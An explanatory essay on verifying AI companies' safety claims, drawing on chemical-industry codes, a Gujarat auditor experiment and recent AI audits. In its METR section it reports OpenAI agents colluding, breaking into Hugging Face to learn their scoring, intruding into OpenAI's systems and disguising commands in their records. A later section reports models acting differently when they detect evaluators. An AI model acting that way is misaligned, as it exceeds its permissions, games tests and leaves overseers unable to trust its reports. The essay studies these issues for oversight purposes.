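| Strict filters against biological misuse | Yes. Customers can see the filters, and rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic |
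| Refusing the Pentagon's demands | Yes, but as evidence of principle more than of careful testing |
| Keeping Mythos from general release between February and June | Partly. It gave up some of its lead, but outsiders can't see all the reasons |
| Supporting SB 53 | Partly. It was politically risky, but the law also binds competitors |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Partly. It loses revenue, but keeps models away from rivals |
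| Detailed safety reports | Only when they contain bad news that somebody can check |
| Supporting export controls | Weakly. They mostly hurt Chinese competitors |
| An essay on AI policy | No. Any company could publish one |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | No. The gift would cost a careless company just as much |

The Mythos delay deserves more credit than the others in the middle group. Constantin reports that Amodei estimated the delay used up much of a lead of several months. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could nearly match Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the lead was short. Anthropic reduced its sacrifice a little by giving selected partners early access.

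Retreats should be judged by how much less likely a careful company would have been to make them. Four of Calvin's items, as Mowshowitz lists them, are weak evidence by this test: Anthropic's team for designing its own chips, its enormous deals for computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they came before his call for slower progress. They may well make the world more dangerous, but a careful company that believed it had to stay at the front would do the same.

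Dropping the unilateral pause is stronger evidence. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. A careful company could honestly decide that it had promised something it couldn't deliver, but a careless one would be even more eager to drop the promise, and Anthropic dropped it before the problem it feared had arisen. Calvin said the separate compliance framework had no binding rules for models used inside the company. That counts less against Anthropic, because most companies' lawyers would advise putting as little as possible in a document that regulators can enforce.

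Two other items were just statements: the letter to Congress about break-ins by Anthropic's models, and a comment after the 2026 White House accord on superintelligence that "you can't do safety from second place". The letter is more troubling, because Anthropic was minimising its own failure when writing to people who were considering how to regulate it. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the draft bill better.

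The draft bill is the most revealing item on Calvin's list. According to Mowshowitz, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, and that it would revise the section on state law. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company seemed to be putting its business interests first. A draft is partly a bargaining position, and this one also contained rules that would have restricted Anthropic. But the company wrote it for legislators, not the public, so it is better evidence than an essay by its chief executive of what Anthropic was willing to accept.

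Both men also chose their own examples. A large company makes thousands of decisions a year, so an admirer or a critic could find nine that support their view. To judge whether the examples were typical, a reader would need to see the decisions that neither man mentioned, including ones that Calvin could not have known about and Amodei had no reason to bring up.

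## Inspection in the chemical industry and in Gujarat

An outside inspector could look at decisions that neither a company's chief executive nor its critics would choose to list, and the company would no longer be the only judge of whether it had kept its promises. But inspectors can check the wrong thing, or rely on income from the company they inspect. The American chemical industry brought in outside auditors to certify that its members were following a safety code, and researchers found no effect on pollution or accidents. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, and the auditors told the truth much more often.

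### A code without inspectors

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most people didn't distinguish one from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%.

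The industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The association hoped to make members safer and so improve the public's opinion of them. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have written environmental codes in industries that people consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

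Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no targets for pollution. Members had to achieve "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox point out that a company could do that by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

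### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the code with the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government database in which factories report how much of each toxic chemical they release. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these members owned roughly a third of the plants. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol, and adjusted for each plant's size and branch of the industry.

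Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join. Once the code existed, members improved no faster than other firms, and possibly more slowly. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher than in the late 1980s, while members' was only about 2 points higher.

The evidence that the code slowed members' progress is fairly weak. When King and Lenox looked only at how firms changed after joining or leaving, they found no statistically significant effect, but few firms did either, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully. Members and non-members together cut their toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more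 efficient production.

A bigger difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. If the firms that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to cut, the code would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too, even though nothing had changed there. This method works only if cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another.

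Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so this was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain, because an earlier version of the study with fewer plants mostly found no difference in pollution per employee, with a few tests showing an increase of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee. But members did not pollute less on average in either version.

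King and Lenox suggest how a code might make things worse. If every member can display the same badge, outsiders have more trouble telling bad firms from good ones, and a bad firm can relax its efforts. In Spence's terms, joining was a poor signal because it cost a careless firm no more than a careful one. It may even have been worth more to the careless firm, which had more to hide.

The code did better on accidents, even before anyone outside checked it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and can kill its workers, while steady pollution mostly harms the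 neighbours. If that is right, private safety work at an AI company may be better at preventing model theft than at preventing harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

### Certificates that didn't measure pollution

King and Lenox had argued that a code like this might need "informed outsiders" to investigate and punish members. The industry partly accepted the idea, announcing in 2002 that independent auditors would certify its members and making this compulsory from 2005. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

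Later evidence is less favorable. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

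Certification may still have had some effect despite these results. In a preliminary 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues saw signs that certified plants were doing better by 2009 and 2010, so the benefits may have been slow to arrive. The auditors may also have had less left to improve. According to the draft, laws and regulations covered 13% of the code's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

The auditors visited a company's headquarters and some of its plants to see whether it had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress. The most obvious weakness was that they didn't certify that emissions were below any particular level, so a heavily polluting plant could pass if its paperwork was good. An auditor of an AI company could make the same mistake by confirming that the company has a safety framework, a responsible executive and a schedule of tests, without checking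 what its models do.

The association wanted certification to improve its members' behaviour and increase public confidence, but none of these researchers measured its effect on confidence. The polls that King and Lenox cite end in 1990, a few months after the code began, so they can't show whether the code or the certificates won back any of the trust the industry had lost.

### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

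Auditors in Gujarat did have to measure pollution, but the system still failed. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Under the usual system, a plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state pollution regulator.

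Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the inspected party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. One of their examples is certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that Responsible Care members can combine with their own certificate.

The High Court had tried to keep the auditors honest. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind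 of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

Auditors had little reason to report accurately, because strict ones risked losing customers to lenient ones. The regulator thought the reports were useless for catching polluters, so it barely read them, which made it even safer to invent the numbers.

### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and chose 233 of them at random for the new rules. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

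- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

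Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes in both groups. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed pollution again.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
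| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False passes (the difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Average pollution in the final survey, in standard deviations from the average repeat measurement | 0.076 above | 0.135 below |
| Readings within the legal limit in the final survey | 57.3% | 60.0% |

The figures for the new system are approximate, because they come from adding the researchers' estimated effects to the averages for the usual system.

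False passes fell by 81% under the new system. Under the usual system, auditors had reported 73% of readings for soot and dust from boilers as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors had evidently learned to report numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. The new system reduced this habit but did not end it.

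Auditors reported more violations under the new system because their incentives had changed, not because it attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants that weren't paying it.

Plants also polluted less when their auditors were more truthful. Average pollution in the final survey was 0.211 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.114 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

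The improvement came mainly from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time when a plant was only slightly over. Truthful reports gave the worst plants a reason to clean up because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

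The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The changes also plausibly depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work, and if nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take both the flat fee and a bribe.

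The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### How much a pass should count

The same arithmetic that applies to a company's statements also applies to an auditor's. Suppose again that an outsider gives a 40% chance that a firm is careful. An independent auditor passes 95% of careful firms and 30% of careless ones. If the firm passes, the chance that it is careful becomes

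0.40 × 0.95 / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30) ≈ 0.68

Now suppose that the auditor needs the firm's business, and passes 90% of careless firms. The result is

0.40 × 0.95 / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90) ≈ 0.41

This is no better than the firm saying "we take safety seriously". Both auditors treat careful firms the same way, so a careful firm gains nothing from hiring the lenient one and loses most of the credit it could have earned. After a fail from the lenient auditor, the chance that the firm is careful would drop to 25%, but that auditor would fail only 8% of firms.

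Those pass rates are invented, but there are real ones from Gujarat. If auditors passed every reading that was within the limit, they also passed about 65% of the readings over it under the usual system, and about 14% under the new one. Someone who initially thought a reading had a 40% chance of being within the limit should have raised that to about 51% after a pass under the usual system, and to about 83% after a pass under the new one. A pass from the plants' own auditors was therefore slight evidence of compliance, probably too slight to make their reports worth reading.

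A missing report can also be informative. In each year of the experiment, around 30% of the plants submitted no audit, even though the regulator could have closed them for it. Some had good excuses, such as having changed their products, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants under the usual system were avoiding the audit. If audits are voluntary, careless firms can skip them without giving an excuse.

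### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Gujarat's auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods, so if their numbers differed widely and consistently, the auditor had most likely been careless or dishonest. Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way. For example, a second team could repeat the test for interference with logs on the same saved copy of the model.

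Many of the most serious questions are harder to check. Two honest experts might disagree about whether a model would give real help to someone attacking a power grid, or whether it would behave differently once it was more capable. Nobody can pay them bonuses for accuracy without knowing the right answer. Paying them to agree would be worse, because they could earn the bonus by repeating the conventional opinion. Random assignment and a central fund would still remove an auditor's reason to please the company, but auditors would still have no way to measure these risks.

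Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and found that nearly all had specific standards for the auditor to apply. An inspector of organic food works from a federal definition of "organic". They warn that audits of vague goals can become "cheap talk". Companies can also overstate what a narrow result shows. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy on a test that used a civil liberties group's method. That result did not settle the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected images of people's faces.

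Even a truthful and relevant audit may not earn the public's trust. Gujarat's audit reports went to the regulator, and Duflo and colleagues didn't ask the factories' neighbours whether they felt safer. The regulator knew how the new auditors got their work and could see how often repeat measurements confirmed the auditors' own. A member of the public who sees only a certificate has none of this information.

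This affects the arithmetic because outsiders have to use the pass rates they believe in, which may not be the real ones. Suppose an auditor fails 70% of careless firms, but an outsider assumes that any auditor paid by an AI company will pass nearly all of them. After a pass, the outsider will still put the chance that the firm is careful at 41%. If the outsider thinks the auditor is equally likely to be strict or lenient, the figure is 51%. It reaches 68% only if the outsider has good reason to believe the auditor is strict. Planned audits of AI companies will therefore have to use independent auditors and show outsiders that they are independent.

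## Outside investigators and auditors of AI companies

Since 2023, a few outsiders have examined matters that AI companies normally keep private. In each case the company decided whom to let in and roughly what they could look at. The findings may still be right, but anyone who distrusts the company has some reason to distrust the investigators it chose. Under an accord with the White House, six companies have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The accord has almost no rules about who those auditors should be or what they should do.

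### The review of OpenAI's board crisis

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board existed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, so many people suspected that the directors had seen something dangerous.

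The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, far better access than most outsiders get. In March 2024, OpenAI published only a short summary of their findings. According to the summary, the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI announced at the same time that Altman was rejoining the board.

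Two months later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said on a podcast that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's chairman answered by citing the review's conclusion that the dismissal wasn't about safety. Both could be right, because a director might lose trust in an executive over his statements about safety without thinking any product is dangerous. The lawyers had probably seen enough to settle the point, but the public had only a summary published by OpenAI, the company under review.

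### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents meant to work separately found a way to cooperate during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published that August, is much longer and more detailed than the WilmerHale summary, and METR wrote it under its own name.

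Three people did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done, including their unedited written reasoning. The plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, first after METR asked how it had put the data together and again after METR noted that the data were incomplete, so they spent six days there over three visits. The report would have contained a mistake if they had stopped after two days, because they learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

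METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, not to steal the answers. Many joined in despite recognising that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. METR also found that agents tampered with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had at some point disguised which command it was running. METR saw this only on a small scale, but auditors of AI agents will have to consider that the agents may have altered the evidence.

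OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered. METR did not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own computers, OpenAI's internal investigation, or its plans for preventing a repeat. Some of the agents' communication was missing from the data. The three investigators couldn't read everything they did have, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

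OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. For example, METR had quoted the agents' reasoning over a hundred times in the private version, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. To limit the damage from redactions, they agreed that METR could always describe the terms of the work, and that METR would state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't acknowledge. METR stated that OpenAI had not. This arrangement is clever because readers can learn whether the missing material matters without seeing it, though they have to trust METR's judgment.

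A commenter in the online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI, not METR, for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms for access" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like the National Transportation Safety Board's, the US agency that can investigate a plane crash without the airline's permission.

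METR thinks serious incidents call for a fuller investigation than it was able to do at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had taught the model to misbehave, and whether the developer's remedies would fix the cause. That could take weeks or months. METR suggests that narrower investigations, like the one it did in August, could get basic facts to the public sooner.

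The public learned another part of the story from the New York Times, which reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that the Times had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing.

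Those emails are the kind of informal safety deliberation that outsiders most want to know about. OpenAI had asked METR to explain only the agents' behaviour. WilmerHale had investigated the managers, but the public saw only a summary. The two reviews gave outsiders a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents had argued with each other, but almost no information about how its executives had.

### METR's independence

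METR took no fee from OpenAI, which is its standard policy. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth during the investigation. METR used the models to run experiments and analyse the transcripts, so OpenAI was mostly covering a cost of the investigation. OpenAI could still withhold this benefit next time.

Olson reports that many AI safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of models, and take money from funders who focus on the risk of human extinction, all of which critics object to. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. When Anthropic suggested METR as a possible evaluator, sceptics pointed to a "laundry list of financial and personal ties" between the two organisations, which they thought would make METR unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors. Olson doesn't list the ties, so it is hard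 to judge how serious they are. Someone who thinks that talk of extinction is overblown would also object to the funders' outlook, even if METR had no ties to Anthropic.

Some ties between auditors and AI companies are hard to avoid, because few people understand how companies build the most advanced models, and many of them learned it at those companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because if one is missing, "that role can't be audited" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). If METR refused to hire former lab employees, it would look more independent but would probably do its job less well.

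The best evidence that outside investigators have an incentive to please AI companies comes from METR. In a footnote, it writes that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". It says it was aware that a bad experience might discourage AI developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. Auditors in Gujarat had to please the factories they audited because those factories paid them. METR has a similar but weaker incentive because it relies on companies for invitations rather than fees.

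METR didn't have to admit this, which makes its other statements somewhat easier to believe. Its report was also unflattering to OpenAI. But OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in, so METR wasn't exposing a secret. An investigation that found something the company had denied would be a harder test.

METR depends on AI companies' permission rather than their fees, so paying it from a neutral fund would not end that dependence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* recommends both independent funding and guaranteed access, and warns that without them the public will not see evaluators as independent, however good their intentions. It also recommends that companies disclose the terms on which they work with reviewers. In many cases, it notes, the companies have paid these reviewers for other testing and hired away their staff with better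 pay. An evaluator who hopes to work at a company such as Anthropic has a reason to soften criticism of it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 would depend less on occasional invitations. Amodei promised them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic can redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but it can't remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. OpenAI made a similar promise. By November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

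Chiodo thinks that a company whose first proposal includes a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since an evaluator who published a working method of attack would make people less safe. But a company can call a great deal "proprietary". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A statement like METR's about redactions at OpenAI would help here too, if Anthropic allows its evaluators to make one.

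Both critics also worry that evaluators who work in a company's offices will make friends with its staff. Chiodo describes them going to staff drinks on Friday nights and finding it hard to criticise people they like, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This worry is in tension with Chiodo's advice that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because someone with a million documents and nobody to ask can't get anything done.

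The conflict between access and independence is particularly awkward for anyone who wants to know how a company discusses risk. An outside evaluator who is only given transcripts would never see a staff thread about a model that interfered with its logs, unless somebody included it. An evaluator working inside the company could read the thread that day, ask the engineer about it, and notice if nobody looked again at the next checkpoint. But that evaluator might well have come to see the manager as a reasonable person doing a difficult job, and leave the episode out of the report. Limiting each evaluator to a year or so inside the company would probably help, as would barring evaluators from joining its staff soon afterwards.

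METR has also reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. This verdict is more informative than a plain pass, since a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would have approved the methodology too. But if the reasoning in Anthropic's report was doubtful, the assurance that the risk was low has to rest partly on METR's own judgement. That helps readers who trust METR more than Anthropic, but does very little for those who think the two are too close.

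### Models that recognise their examiners

Even an independent evaluator may have trouble measuring how models behave with ordinary users. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that with newer models "that's actually no longer visible".

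Surprise factory inspections work because a manager may clean up when inspectors are due. They are less useful for AI if the model can distinguish an inspector from a customer. Chiodo would sample models' behavior when they haven't detected that they are being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real conversations won't help anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors will probably need to sample this behavior and also look for problems that haven't happened yet, and they should report how likely it is that the model detected the test.

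### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that it asks of companies training and deploying the most advanced models:

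1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
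4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If a company does all this, people outside the management chain will hear about dangers that might otherwise stay in a chat channel. The board committee may be the most useful part, because it lets a worried engineer get evidence to people who can overrule the chief executive. Companies made looser promises to the White House in 2023, and the new accord at least calls for an outside check on whether their controls work.

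The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and quotes Trump as saying it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. David Sacks was more satisfied, and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

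The original text had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

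These dates are easy to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the companies set no date for finishing an audit.

### What the accord leaves open

The companies' deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before their deadline for setting the standards those auditors will apply. Each company will write its own standards, so, as with the chemical industry's certificates, a company could pass by setting itself modest standards and meeting them. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has yet defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

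Desai (2026), a professional auditor, complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to assess them. It could also agree on a narrow scope that leaves out its worst risks, and let customers mistake the result for a general endorsement. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

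Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment, and accreditation rules would keep out some of its competitors. Her complaint is still correct, and it would also apply to her own firm. Without such rules, AI companies can shop for a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

Shopping around can do harm even if every auditor is honest. Take the imaginary independent auditor who passes 95% of careful firms and 30% of careless ones, so that a pass raises the chance that a firm is careful from 40% to 68%. Now suppose that a firm can quietly try three such auditors and show the public only the result it likes best. If the auditors make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them passes a careless firm is

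1 − 0.70³ ≈ 0.66

and a careful firm is almost certain to get a pass. After a pass, the chance that the firm is careful is only

0.40 × 1.00 / (0.40 × 1.00 + 0.60 × 0.66) ≈ 0.50

A pass now raises the outsider's estimate by 10 points instead of 28, although all three auditors did the same work as before. Companies could prevent this by naming their auditor in advance and publishing every result. A careful company would lose almost nothing by doing this, so a refusal would suggest that a company is not careful.

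The accord also doesn't settle what auditors will see or how much of their work anyone else will see. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. If the committee receives a damning report, it can make management fix the problem, but it doesn't have to tell the public, and the company faces no penalty if it does nothing. The accord might therefore make the companies noticeably safer while giving outsiders little new reason to rely on them. For example, if an auditor read the thread about the training run and told the committee that the manager should have stopped, the next model might be better, but nobody outside the company would know why.

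### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, addresses many of these gaps. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third parties rigorously checking leading developers' safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also judge a company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

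One proposal would have auditors examine the whole company and not just its models, because a model can do harm before it is released. Auditors would look at how the company trains its models, uses its computing power, guards against theft, and makes decisions about safety. They could read governance records and interview staff. Of all the schemes so far, this comes closest to inspecting a staff thread about safety and what happened after it.

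Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an audit can establish. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. This level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all advanced AI. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the organisation. Companies with the most advanced models should aim for this level soon. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

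This scale implies that a company could pass any audit available today while misleading the auditors on a serious matter, which is slightly alarming. METR's six days at OpenAI would presumably rank near the bottom, since OpenAI chose the period and supplied the data. An outsider mainly worried about a company's honesty should give a first-level audit only modest weight, however competent the auditors.

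Companies change their models constantly, so an audit may be out of date within weeks. Under the proposal, each audit conclusion would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically if one of them stopped being true. Slow-changing matters such as safety culture would get occasional deep reviews, a major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the rest.

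To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would make them disclose their financial relationships, standardise their contracts so that companies couldn't shop for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period before anyone moved between a lab and an audit firm. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, but would let auditing begin without one. The Gujarat experiment suggests that postponing this change is risky.

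They would also set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning large consulting fees from it. The board inspects the auditors of listed companies and can bar them from auditing those companies. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the American system relies on the threat of inspection rather than on changing how auditors are paid, as Gujarat's experiment did. In the AI version, the government would approve the oversight body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

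The case for outside auditing of AI companies rests largely on other industries. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and product-testing laboratories, which publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. Such arrangements are therefore possible, but they can also fail badly, as happened at Enron, and none of these examples shows that the public would believe an AI auditor. Several of the 40-odd people who contributed to the paper, including three at METR, work for organisations that test AI systems and would benefit from more auditing. They also know more than most people about what current audits miss, and their low opinion of today's assurance reflects badly on their own field.

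### A standards body for the industry

Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, whose fees fund it.

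An industry body could hire people who understand the technology, pay them well and change its tests quickly, all of which governments find difficult. A shared body would also remove one of an auditor's reasons to be lenient, because a company couldn't switch to another auditor.

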